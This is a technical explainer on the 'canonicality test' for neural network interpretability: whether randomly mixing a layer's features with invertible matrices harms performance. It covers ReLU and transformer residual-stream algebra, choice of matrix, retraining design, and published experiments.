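# The canonicality test: does randomly mixing a network's learned features harm its performance?

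## The proposal and the first objections to it

An artificial neural network is a program that uses several layers to turn an input (a photograph, say) into an output (the word "cat"). Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the middle layers should stand for, so researchers who want to understand a network have to work out afterwards whether they stand for anything.

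The canonicality test is one proposed way to check whether a network's learned features are meaningful. It mixes the features with a random matrix and measures whether the network performs worse. A drop in performance counts in favour of the original features. If performance doesn't drop, the original features are just one of endlessly many sets that would work equally well, and it is hard to justify reading meaning into that particular set.

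The idea comes from a 2015 comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-running interest in the risks of AI. The proposal was one sentence long, nobody in the thread ran the experiment, and the proposer gave up most of the idea within a few replies. Researchers have nevertheless published several versions of the experiment, and their results look contradictory only because the experiments differed.

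### Units, axes and mixing

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer computes for it. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of whiskers, and it may or may not have its own unit. Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* describes small networks that must pass many features through a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct them. If such a network keeps all of its features, some of them have to share units.

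Take a layer with only two units. One of them, c, is high for cats, and the other, d, is high for dogs. A photograph of a cat gives c = 3 and d = 1. Now replace the two numbers by their sum and their difference:

s = c + d
t = c − d

The photograph now gives s = 4 and t = 2. This loses no information, because s and t determine the old numbers: c = (s + t)/2 and d = (s − t)/2. A matrix whose effect can be undone like this is called invertible. If the matrix gave the sum twice instead, the cat photograph would give 4 and 4, but so would a dog photograph with c = 1 and d = 3, and no later calculation could tell them apart.

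The lists (3, 1) and (4, 2) describe the same state of the layer in different bases. A basis is the set of directions (axes) used to write the state as coordinates. Mixing means multiplying a representation by a random invertible matrix, so that each new coordinate combines many old ones.

In this tiny example, the new coordinates happen to be easy to name because the two units are related and the weights are tidy. The sum is roughly "there is a pet in the picture" and the difference is "more cat than dog". With a hundred units and random weights, a new coordinate would be a mixture that no word describes, something like 0.3 of cat, minus 1.2 of dog, plus 0.7 of bicycle, and so on for ninety-seven more terms.

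A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training procedure treats differently from other directions. Applying a function to each number separately singles out axes in this way, while multiplying by a matrix doesn't by itself. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. In the example, it would be applied to c and d, not to s or t.

### How the proposal came up

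Sotala (2015), in *[link] New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*, pointed LessWrong's readers on 1 November to his essay from the month before, *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, about how hard it would be to get an AI to learn human values. He had become less worried about this, partly because machines seemed to pick up complicated concepts without much help. His example was a learning algorithm that only has to decide whether English sentences are valid. He wrote that, as a side effect, it builds an internal representation of the world that captures many of the world's regularities.

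One commenter (the proposer, from here on) said they had yet to see a paper that convincingly showed neural networks learning natural representations of the world, and linked two that seemed to refute the idea. Both papers concern adversarial examples, which are images that a network gets wrong after someone alters them too slightly for a human to notice.

The proposer's second point was about a different part of the essay. Sotala had suggested that human values might leave many degrees of freedom, so that an AI could learn them, behave well in every test, and later extend them in a way most people would hate. The proposer took this as a claim about statistical identifiability, meaning whether the data and assumptions determine the answer. The canonicality test concerns the same kind of problem on a smaller scale. If a scrambled list of numbers fits the data exactly as well as the original,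 the data don't determine which list is right.

A commenter called Vika answered with a counterexample, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). The paper reports single cells that track line lengths, brackets and quotes in networks that read text one character at a time. Evidence like this leads people to say a network has learned something real, because a cell that switches on inside quotation marks looks a lot like a concept of quotation.

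The proposer agreed that many papers find features with nice interpretations, and said that such representations nevertheless seem to fail obvious tests of naturalness once somebody analyses them thoroughly. Another commenter asked the proposer to "taboo" the phrase "natural representations", which on LessWrong is a request to say what you mean without using the word. The proposer didn't know how to define it. In place of a definition came four properties that a representation should have before anyone calls it natural:

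1. It performs well on other data sets from the same domain.
2. It transfers well to new domains.
3. It is robust to changes in the input image that people cannot see.
4. It is canonical, in the sense that performance should suffer when a random invertible linear transformation of the learned features takes their place.

The items about data are familiar demands on any learning system, and the thread treated them that way. One commenter pointed out that robustness to invisible changes is hard to apply to text, because any edit to a sentence is perceptible. The same commenter wondered how a network trained on English would do on LaTeX code, and expected its tracking of brackets and quotes to carry over. Another commenter, presumably Sotala since he defends the essay's claim as his own, said he never meant that existing algorithms had all four properties. He thought word embeddings, which represent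 each word as a list of numbers, were clear progress on performance and transfer. He quoted a description of a network that learned to place pictures near the matching words. When first shown cats, it placed them in the area around "dog" and close to "cat". He also expected future algorithms to deal with adversarial examples, but he didn't address canonicality.

Canonicality is the only one of the four items that requires changing the network's internals to test. Researchers can test the other three by giving the network new inputs and observing its outputs, and they could test a person in much the same way.

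### Which way the test runs

In mathematics, a canonical choice is one that the problem itself determines, with no arbitrary decision by whoever is solving it. The proposer wants learned features to be canonical so that a single hidden unit can be called meaningful, for example as the cat unit. This requires that a random combination of many units not be equally meaningful, since a blend of cats, dogs and a hundred other things wouldn't mean much. If the blends work as well as the individual units, there is no reason to single out the cat unit as meaningful.

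A representation passes the test if mixing its features harms the network's performance, and fails otherwise. Harm counts as a pass because it would mean that the network depended on having those particular axes. This is easy to get backwards, because engineers usually want systems that keep working when disturbed, and the list has robustness to small changes right above canonicality.

Most of the later problems with the test come from a gap in this reasoning. The reason given for the test concerns what the units mean, but the test measures performance. Connecting the two requires a further premise, roughly that if the units mean more than their mixtures do, the network must be relying on that and will perform worse without it. The proposer never stated this premise, and it isn't obvious, since a network could have meaningful units and perform just as well after someone mixed them.

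The proposer was confident that neural networks fail the canonicality test, and wrote in the comment that they therefore "almost fundamentally cannot learn natural representations". The proposer based this prediction on how networks work, without any measurements. The reasoning was probably that every layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a network that can use the original numbers can also use any invertible mixture of them.

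### The objections

The first reply to this, also in the thread under Sotala's post, questioned whether canonicality is necessary at all. It made two separate points.

The first objection is that the effect depends on where you mix. A nonlinearity is the function, such as the ReLU, that a layer applies to each number separately. The commenter was sure that mixing the numbers going into it would destroy performance. If you mix the numbers coming out, the units will stop looking meaningful, but the algorithm will still work well because the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse of the mixing. Under the proposal, then, the same layer would count as natural just before its ReLU and unnatural just after, which is probably not what people mean by a natural representation of cats.

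The other objection is to the test's unstated premise that mixing preserves meaning if it preserves performance. This objection would hold even if everyone agreed on where to mix. If a network performs just as well after mixing, it doesn't follow that the original representation was unnatural, or that all the mixed ones are as natural as the original. Suppose a clinic replaces each patient's height and weight with two other numbers: twice the height minus the weight, and the height plus three times the weight. This mixture is invertible, so if the clinic corrects every formula downstream, each patient gets exactly the same dose as before. Height and weight are still the better way to describe a patient, but checking the doses can't show this.

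The proposer partly conceded and restated the complaint without mentioning performance. Many papers argue that a network has learned natural representations by looking at what individual hidden units respond to. They could instead have looked at the space that the whole hidden layer spans, which mixing does not change. If a weighted sum of the layer's numbers separates cats from dogs, a sum with different weights will still do so after mixing. But a claim about one unit depends on which axes the network ended up with, and if every mixture would have worked equally well, something must have picked these axes out of all the others. The proposer said such an argument relies on "a sort of delicate symmetry-breaking", which could come only from the training procedure or from noise in the data, not from the model itself. The argument could still work if someone explained why the symmetry broke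 in a natural way.

This position is much better than the original one. On this view, pictures of what single units respond to are weak evidence until someone explains the choice of axes, but that isn't a fault in any representation.

The next reply accounted for them, at least in part. The model does break the symmetry, because pointwise nonlinearities (functions applied to each unit separately) introduce a preferred basis. According to the reply, they also make individual units much more meaningful than linear combinations of units. The proposer had meanwhile come to the same conclusion after discussing the matter with other people, and conceded. The proposer still wanted an explanation of why the preferred basis ends up as meaningful as it does, but called this a much more minor objection.

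Researchers who reverse-engineer networks now say "privileged basis" for what the thread called a preferred one, and they largely agree with the reply about where it comes from. In *coordinate free interpretability theory*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum (a sister site of LessWrong for technical work), one contributor says a privileged basis typically comes from the choice of architecture, particularly activation functions such as the ReLU. The contributor doesn't expect it to come from the data, because a network should lose any axes the data has at its first linear layer. The random starting weights shouldn't create one either, because people usually draw them from a Gaussian distribution, which looks the same in every direction. On this account, the proposer was mostly wrong about the cause, because the model breaks the symmetry and noise in the data does little.

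The surviving objection was probably not minor. The reply had combined the claim that nonlinearities privilege the units with the claim that this makes the units meaningful. The first follows from how a ReLU works, but the second doesn't follow from the first. In an untrained network with random weights, ReLUs act on single units just as they do in a trained one, so the axes are exactly as privileged, yet the units represent nothing in particular. Whatever makes a trained unit respond to quotation marks must therefore come from training on text. At most, the nonlinearity makes training more likely to put that response in a single unit. Experiments would be needed to show how strong this effect is and whether it occurs in every architecture, and the thread included none.

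### What someone running the test has to decide

The proposal is one sentence long and leaves open four choices that anyone turning it into an experiment has to make.

The test requires choosing where to mix the features and which kind of random invertible matrix to use. "The learned features" could mean the values before or after the nonlinearity, and the first objection showed that this choice can reverse the result. Some invertible matrices are rotations, which preserve all lengths and angles. Others shrink the values along certain directions almost to zero, which might harm a network whether or not its axes matter.

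The test also depends on adaptation, meaning what may change after the mixing. The thread hardly discusses this, although the claim that mixing after a nonlinearity is harmless makes sense only if the next layer can adjust. If every later weight stays frozen, almost any trained network will collapse and so pass the test. If the next layer's weights are multiplied by the inverse of the mixing matrix, the network computes exactly what it did before and must fail. Both results are predictable without examining the network, so we learn nothing about a particular network from either. The informative versions of the test fall between these two, where part of the network has to relearn from the mixed features.

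In the proposal, "performance" seems to mean accuracy on the original task, but the test could also measure how fast a network learns or how accurate it is on new data. Because the proposer's reason for the test was about meaning, one could instead compare what units and mixtures respond to, without measuring accuracy at all. One of the two papers linked at the start of the thread did this in 2013 and found random directions about as interpretable as single units.

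The proposer offered canonicality as a necessary condition for calling a representation natural, so failing the test would disqualify a representation, but passing would not prove that its units mean anything. The first objector denied that failing disqualifies a representation. A drop in performance is primarily evidence that the rest of the network, or the procedure that retrained it, depended on the original axes. An untrained ReLU network also depends on its axes, even though its units are meaningless.

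## Choosing where to mix and with which matrix

The first objector in the 2015 thread was sure that mixing before a nonlinearity destroys performance and that mixing after it does no lasting harm. A short algebraic argument mostly confirms this for ReLU networks. Transformers are harder to analyze because one part has no built-in axes and the part next to it does.

### Mixing after the nonlinearity

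Let h be the list of numbers a layer outputs, and suppose the next layer begins by multiplying h by a weight matrix W. Someone replaces h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. Compensation means also replacing W with WA⁻¹, where A⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes A. The next layer then computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh

which is what it computed before. This holds for every input and every invertible A, and nothing further along changes either, because the later layers only receive this result.

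Suppose a layer has two ReLU units and the network outputs their sum, so W is (1, 1). Let A be the sum-and-difference matrix from the cat and dog example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). If an input gives (3, 0) after the ReLU, the output is 3. Mixing turns (3, 0) into (3, 3). The compensated weights WA⁻¹ are (1, 0), and applying them to (3, 3) gives 3 again. The first new coordinate is the sum of the old units, so the next layer just copies it.

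The proof requires the step after the mixing to be linear in its input. Many image networks apply max-pooling between the ReLU and the next weights, keeping only each unit's largest value over a small patch of the image. The order of pooling and mixing affects the result, so in these networks the mixing has to come after the pooling. If several later layers take the same output as input, each needs its own compensation for the mixing.

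Compensation doesn't make the axes of a ReLU layer arbitrary, though. Suppose the layer outputs (0, 3). The matrix A turns that into (3, −3), but a ReLU can't output −3. The layer therefore could not have computed the mixed list with any weights; that takes an extra matrix after the ReLU. Training could not have produced most of the alternatives that the proposer had in mind for a ReLU layer's output.

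### Mixing before the nonlinearity

We can also apply the same matrix to the pre-activations. Without mixing, the ReLU turns the pre-activations (−3, 1) into (0, 1), which gives the output 1, and turns (−3, 0) into (0, 0), which gives the output 0. Mixing changes the first pair to (−2, −4) and the second to (−3, −3), and the ReLU then sets all four numbers to zero. The next layer receives (0, 0) for both inputs, so no retraining of later layers can produce different outputs for them.

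The mixed layer can also keep distinctions that the original dropped. The original network turned both (−3, 0) and (−1, −2) into (0, 0) at the ReLU. After mixing, the second pair of pre-activations is (−3, 1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1). Mixing before a ReLU therefore changes which information gets through without necessarily reducing the total. Mixing will still usually hurt a trained network, because training adjusted the earlier weights to suit the original cut-offs.

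Some matrices do no damage even here. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which ones. For a function f that acts on each unit separately, they looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B satisfying

f(Ax) = B f(x) for every x

If mixing by a matrix A before the nonlinearity has the same effect as mixing by some matrix B after it, the next layer can compensate. For the ReLU, A has to be a permutation combined with positive rescaling, which means it can reorder the units and multiply each one by its own positive number but can't blend them. For example, A can swap two units and double one of them, because ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x).

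The argument compares slopes. Suppose the first new unit's pre-activation is a times x₁ plus c times x₂, with a and c both nonzero. When x₁ is positive and changes slightly, the first output on the right-hand side of the equation changes at a fixed rate, given by an entry of B. On the left-hand side, it changes at rate a if the pre-activation is positive and doesn't change if the pre-activation is negative. Moving x₂ far enough in one direction makes the pre-activation positive, and moving it far enough in the other makes it negative, all without changing x₁. The rate on the left therefore takes two different values, a and 0, so it can't always equal the fixed rate on the right.

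Each new unit can therefore depend on only one old unit. No two new units can depend on the same old unit, or A wouldn't be invertible, so A can only reorder and rescale units. The scales can't be negative, because when x is negative, ReLU(−x) is positive but ReLU(x) is zero.

Most of this applies beyond the ReLU. The argument only needs a function whose slope varies, so a matrix that blends units can't pass through any ordinary nonlinearity that acts on them separately. Nonlinearities differ in which rescalings they allow. Godfrey and colleagues show that the GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, allows only permutations, with no rescaling. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix passes through.

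They also prove a kind of converse. If every matrix allowed by the ReLU maps a finite set of rays (directions from the origin) onto itself, then all of those rays lie along the units' axes. The ReLU therefore singles out the axes in a precise sense, which they suggest could justify interpreting single units. But the same result holds for an untrained network, so it is at most a reason to look at units first.

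A random rotation is almost never on the allowed list. Godfrey and colleagues note that, with probability 1, no matrix in the next layer can cancel it for all possible inputs. The next layer may still be able to cancel some of it on real data, since a ReLU whose input is always positive leaves that input unchanged. Measuring how much the later layers recover takes an experiment, and Godfrey and colleagues ran one in which those layers retrain after the mixing.

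A convolutional image network repeats the same units, called channels, at every position in the image, so there is also a choice of whether to mix across positions. Godfrey and colleagues mix only the channels, using the same matrix at every position. Mixing positions as well would scramble the image, making it hard to attribute a drop in accuracy to the mixing of channels.

### The residual stream of a transformer

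A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each piece of text. Each block in a long series computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The nonlinearities are inside the blocks and are never applied to the stream itself.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that multiplying every word embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and the following weights by M⁻¹, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates. They say the residual stream also lacks a privileged basis, whereas the units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks have one because they go through an activation function. They think it only makes sense to ask whether a unit is interpretable when the basis is privileged, and even then features may not line up with the units.

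For the residual stream, the algebra goes as follows. Let x be the vector in the stream. A feed-forward block multiplies it by a reading matrix U, applies a nonlinearity f, multiplies by a writing matrix V, and adds the result to x:

x + V f(Ux)

Let Q be a rotation, whose inverse is its transpose Qᵀ. Replace x with Qx, U with UQᵀ, and V with QV. The block now gives

Qx + QV f(UQᵀQx) = Q(x + V f(Ux))

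which is the old result, rotated. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and the writing matrix restores it afterwards, so it doesn't matter that f and Q don't commute. Attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, also read and write through matrices, and the same substitution works for them. The embeddings need the rotation too, and the final matrix that produces the predictions has to undo it. The same Q must appear everywhere, because every block adds to the same vector.

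Nothing so far requires Q to be a rotation. With A and A⁻¹ in place of Q and Qᵀ, the algebra would work for any invertible matrix. The restriction comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before a block reads it. The common version called RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which is its length up to a constant. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use the fact that a rotation preserves length:

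‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

Rotating and then normalising therefore gives the same vector as normalising and then rotating. They use this to prove that one can rotate the whole stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing its output.

A general matrix can change the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so undoing it after normalisation may not give the correct result. Suppose A doubles the first of two coordinates. It turns (5, 0) into (10, 0), so the normalisation divides by twice the original length. It leaves (0, 5) unchanged, so the normalisation divides by the original length. Undoing the doubling then leaves the first vector half as long as it should be and the second correct. Because the error depends on the input, no fixed matrix can correct it for every input.

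*DOTResize* (2025), which shrinks language models by merging units, ran into this problem. Its method uses general invertible matrices, so it splits each one into a rotation and a triangular matrix and passes only the rotation through the normalisation. Without the split, the method fails to converge.

Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which does depend on the axes. The gain can be absorbed into the reading matrix that immediately follows, because scaling a coordinate has the same effect as scaling the matching column of that matrix. *QuaRot* (2024) does this before rotating anything.

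LayerNorm, another common version, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the preceding writing matrices, so that the blocks only add vectors whose coordinates average to zero and the remaining normalization is an RMSNorm.

*KroQuant* (2026) only appears to contradict this, because it tested the normalisation step alone, while Ashkboos and colleagues first rewrite the weights around it. *KroQuant* rotated 32 random vectors of 64 numbers each, normalised them, rotated them back, and compared them with vectors that had only been normalised. The largest difference was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm, which is large when the numbers are typically around 1. LayerNorm therefore depends on the axes, but in a transformer the weights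 around it can absorb that dependence.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried the rotation on a trained language model. The model used an RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, which performed as well as LayerNorm in their set-up. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The model's test loss, a measure of its prediction error, was about 3.02 before the rotation. The rotation raised it slightly on average, by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

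That result checks the algebra and the rounding errors. Their next experiment is more informative about the axes, because the network had to learn under the mixing. They trained one model with a fixed random rotation at every point where a block reads or writes, and another with a different rotation at each of those points. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model. So a transformer can do without a shared set of axes for its residual stream even during training, and the stream fails the canonicality test.

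The proposer's abandoned claim that the model itself has no preferred axes is therefore correct for the residual stream. A rotated stream is also a real alternative, unlike a mixed ReLU output, because the rotated model has the same architecture with different weights. If a trained transformer's residual stream has special axes anyway, training must have caused them, and both Elhage, Lasenby and Olah and *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* point to the optimizer.

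Ashkboos and colleagues use this freedom to compress models. They rotate the signal between blocks so that its axes line up with the directions in which it varies most, then delete the coordinates that vary least. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks it had no special training for. So the axes that training produced weren't the best ones for compression. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that the same symmetry allows a wider stream that computes the same function, so the number of coordinates isn't fixed either.

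A test on a transformer therefore needs to specify where the mixing happens and which kind of matrix it uses. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) applies an arbitrary rotation to the residual stream but only a permutation to the feed-forward units in the same block. A network could fail the canonicality test in the residual stream and pass it a few operations later.

### Permutations, rotations and general matrices

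Which matrix is used matters almost as much as where the mixing happens. The condition number in the last column is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any direction, divided by the smallest.

| Matrix | Blends units? | Can the next layer undo it before a ReLU? | Does it pass through RMSNorm, with gains folded away? | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
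| Positive rescaling of each unit | No | Yes | Not in general | 1 or more |
| Random rotation | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Random invertible matrix | Yes | No | No | Usually well above 1 |

After a ReLU, a linear next layer can undo all four. A permutation is a good control because it disrupts the connections to the next layer without mixing any features. If the network doesn't recover from a permutation, the problem is the retraining procedure.

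For the test itself, a rotation is usually the better choice. The proposal asked for a "random invertible" transformation, but there is no uniform probability distribution over all invertible matrices, for much the same reason that there is none over all positive numbers. The experimenter has to pick a distribution, and the result may depend on it. Rotations do have a uniform distribution, and it takes three steps to draw from it:

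1. Fill a square matrix with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use a standard routine to factor it into QR, where Q is a rotation and R is zero below its diagonal.
3. Wherever the diagonal of R has a negative number, flip the sign of the matching column of Q.

*Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) gives this recipe. It works because applying any fixed rotation to a matrix of independent normal numbers leaves the matrix's distribution unchanged. The distribution of Q must therefore also be unchanged by rotation, and only the uniform distribution has that property.

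The third step is easy to forget, but without it the matrix may not be random. With a single unit, for example, the only two "rotations" are 1 and −1, and a routine that always returns Q = 1 still factors the matrix correctly. *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* includes code with the equivalent correction for complex numbers. Omitting the correction probably does little harm to a canonicality test, since a column with the wrong sign still mixes the units thoroughly, but including it takes only one line of code.

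In a layer of n units, a uniform rotation spreads each unit's value over all n new coordinates, and each coordinate typically gets about 1/√n of it. The model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied had 1,280 coordinates in its stream, so each new coordinate would get about 3% of an old unit's value.

A general invertible matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and the effect of this uneven stretching can be mistaken for an effect of mixing. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and the mixing matrix has condition number 100. Variance grows with the square of the stretch, so after mixing, the variances along different directions differ by a factor of up to 100², or 10,000.

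This slows gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a linear read-out with squared error, the speed of learning along a direction is proportional to the variance along it. If the step size is set to correct the highest-variance direction in one step, the lowest-variance direction loses only a ten-thousandth of its remaining error per step and needs about 6,900 steps to halve it. A much larger step size would overshoot along the highest-variance direction, by more each time. A rotation keeps all the variances equal, so one step corrects every direction.

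The best possible read-out is equally good in both cases. But an experiment that retrains for a fixed number of steps would show a drop in performance, and the network would seem to pass the canonicality test even though its axes didn't cause the drop. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes this worse. If mixing shrinks a direction by a factor of 100, the next layer needs weights 100 times larger to compensate, and the penalty discourages them. A rotation leaves the total penalty on those weights unchanged.

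Such matrices are common. The condition number of a square matrix of independent normal numbers tends to grow in proportion to its width, and for a layer with a few hundred units it is often around a thousand. A study that uses general matrices should at least report their condition numbers. Every invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation, so a useful control is to apply the stretch alone, which has the same condition number but doesn't mix the features. If this control does as much damage as the full matrix under plain gradient descent, the damage probably comes from the stretching.

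### What changes when the predictions don't

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted invertible transformations into small trained networks and compensated for them exactly. In physics, a gauge is a choice of description that makes no observable difference. The predictions could not change, as proved at the start of this section, so Cain measured how the transformations affected the similarities between representations.

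Researchers often judge whether a network represents two inputs as similar by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mixing can change this cosine a lot. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of about 0.71.

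Cain's first network classified small images of handwritten digits. After the compensated mixing, its prediction did not change for any test image, and its raw output scores changed by at most about 0.000015. The cosine between two images' representations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the mixing. The overlap between the two lists (the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists) averaged 0.72.

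Cain reads the overlap of 0.72 as roughly 28% of the neighbours changing, which probably overstates the change. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists, so two lists of ten that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. An overlap of 0.72 means that a little more than eight of the ten neighbours were shared, so the typical share that changed was closer to 16%.

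The second network classified small colour photographs with 68% accuracy. Mixing again left its predictions unchanged, but changed its cosines by 0.05 on average. The neighbour overlap was again 0.72. Cain then varied the condition number on this network. At a condition number of 1, the matrix is a rotation, and the cosines didn't change. At 20, the overlap fell to about 0.63, and about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour.

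These are small networks with one mixed layer each, and Cain acknowledges that residual connections and normalisation may restrict the freedom to mix in larger ones. RMSNorm does restrict it, by ruling out the stretching that changes cosines. Still, the experiment extends the proposer's complaint from single units to distances, because a claim that two inputs are close together holds after a rotation but not after mixing with a general matrix.

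Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening is an invertible transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. In the digits network, the variances along different directions originally ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, a ratio of more than 2,000, and whitening made them all equal. By the gradient-descent argument above, a read-out should learn faster from the whitened features than from the originals. A mixing matrix that stretches the features can therefore improve performance for a fixed amount of training, which is another reason to exclude such matrices from the test.

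Whitening determines lengths and angles but not the axes, because whitened features remain uncorrelated with a variance of 1 however you rotate them. Choosing among those rotations requires something else, such as a nonlinearity, a training procedure, or an assumption about the features.

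## Choosing what may be retrained after mixing

After choosing where to mix features and which matrix to use, an experimenter must decide which weights to retrain. The options range from freezing every weight to retraining every layer after the mixed one on the mixed features. The same network, rotated in the same place by the same matrix, can pass the canonicality test with frozen weights and fail it after retraining.

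### When nothing adapts

If the later weights are frozen, almost any mixing harms performance, because the next layer was trained on the list h and now receives Qh. For a random rotation Q of n units, the cosine between h and Qh is typically about 1/√n in size, or about 0.06 for a layer of 256 units, so the next layer receives something close to a random list of numbers.

But a permutation also harms performance. Suppose the layer has a cat unit c and a dog unit d, and the network answers "cat" whenever c is larger. Swapping the units turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so the network now labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Accuracy on these photographs falls to zero, even though the swap blends nothing and each unit still responds to the same animal. A drop under this rule therefore shows only that the next layer depends on its inputs being in a particular arrangement, which is true of nearly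 every trained network.

Surviving the mixing would also be weak evidence about whether a layer's axes are arbitrary. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) resets one layer of a trained network to the weights it had before training, without retraining anything. It calls the layer "critical" if performance falls and "ambient" if the fall is negligible. An ambient layer might also survive mixing, but probably because the network makes little use of what the layer learned, whether or not its axes are arbitrary.

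*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) studied rotations that arose without anyone applying them, between small transformers trained from five different random seeds. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one transformer's activations failed badly on the others'. When a single rotation was fitted for each pair of models and applied before the same unchanged autoencoder, the autoencoder explained between 97.6% and 99.0% of the variance. The fitted rotations were almost as far from leaving the activations unchanged as random rotations would be. Someone who saw only the failure could easily have concluded that the other models had learned different features.

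Inverting the mixing before the features reach the later layers compensates for it without changing those layers' weights. Experiments that can tell networks apart retrain some of the later weights instead of supplying the inverse.

### When only the next layer relearns

After a nonlinearity, the compensated weights WQᵀ always exist, so the only question is whether training finds them.

Before a ReLU, no such weights exist in general, but the next layer can still recover part of what it lost. A simplified case gives an idea of how much. Suppose a wide layer's pre-activations are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution. We rotate them, apply the ReLU, and ask how well the best linear read-out of the mixed units can reconstruct one of the old units, ReLU(x). It helps to split the ReLU into two parts:

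ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The total variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341, of which the x/2 part contributes 0.25, or 73%.

A random rotation spreads x over all the mixed units, so each is only weakly correlated with x. A linear read-out of many such units recovers almost none of |x|/2. It recovers 73% of the variance of x/2 by combining these weak correlations, but it can't recover the rest because each mixed unit's own absolute-value part acts as noise. Since x/2 accounts for about 73% of the old unit's variance, the next layer recovers about 0.73 × 0.73, or 54%, of that variance. With just two units and a rotation by 45 degrees, the same calculation gives 82%, and a permutation gives 100% at any width.

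Real pre-activations are correlated and rarely centred on zero, so the measured figure is unlikely to be exactly 54%. A refitted layer can still repair much of the damage, but not all of it. The later layers together may repair more, because they have their own nonlinearities and can combine the mixed units in ways that a single matrix can't. This is a reason to retrain all of them, as the three main experiments do.

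### Retraining on a rotated ReLU output

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) started with AlexNet (an image network from 2012) trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They froze everything up to pool5, the output of the last convolutional layer after ReLU and max-pooling. Then they gave the three layers above it new random weights and trained those layers on either the ordinary pool5 output or a randomly rotated version of it.

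The original network's accuracy was 50.3%. After retraining without a rotation it was 51.9%, and after retraining with one it was 51.7%.

Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% because of the extra training, and the rotation lowered it by at most 0.2 points. Without the unrotated condition, we might have credited the rise to the rotation. Zhou and colleagues give a single number for each condition, so even the 0.2-point difference may be noise. By comparison, accuracy was about 0.8 points lower when they trained a similar AlexNet without dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training.

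The pool5 representation fails the canonicality test because the top layers learned the task about as well from random blends of 256 units as from the units themselves. But the same rotation greatly reduced the number of units that matched a concept people can name, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to be measured separately from performance.

The experiment retrained AlexNet's three top layers, which hold more than nine-tenths of its weights, on the full set of training photographs. These layers could always undo the rotation, since the first of them begins with a matrix multiplication. But a smaller read-out trained on only a few hundred photographs might not have learned to use the rotated features as easily.

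### Retraining on rotated pre-activations

Godfrey and colleagues mixed the features before the ReLU instead of after it. They trained a Myrtle CNN, a simple five-layer image network without residual connections, for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was about 87%. They then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix, which mixes the pre-activations. They froze the network up to and including that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs with the same settings. The "rotation penalty" is the network's original accuracy minus its accuracy after this retraining.

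The mixed layer must be frozen in this design. If its weights W could still change, training could turn W into QᵀW, which cancels the rotation before the ReLU acts on it. The experiment would then measure how quickly training can undo the mixing.

The experiment compared random rotations with random permutations combined with positive rescaling. The next layer can undo a rescaled permutation because applying it before or after a ReLU gives the same result. Over ten trials with different random seeds, the rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than the rescaled permutations did. The paper plots the accuracy losses by layer but doesn't include a table of values.

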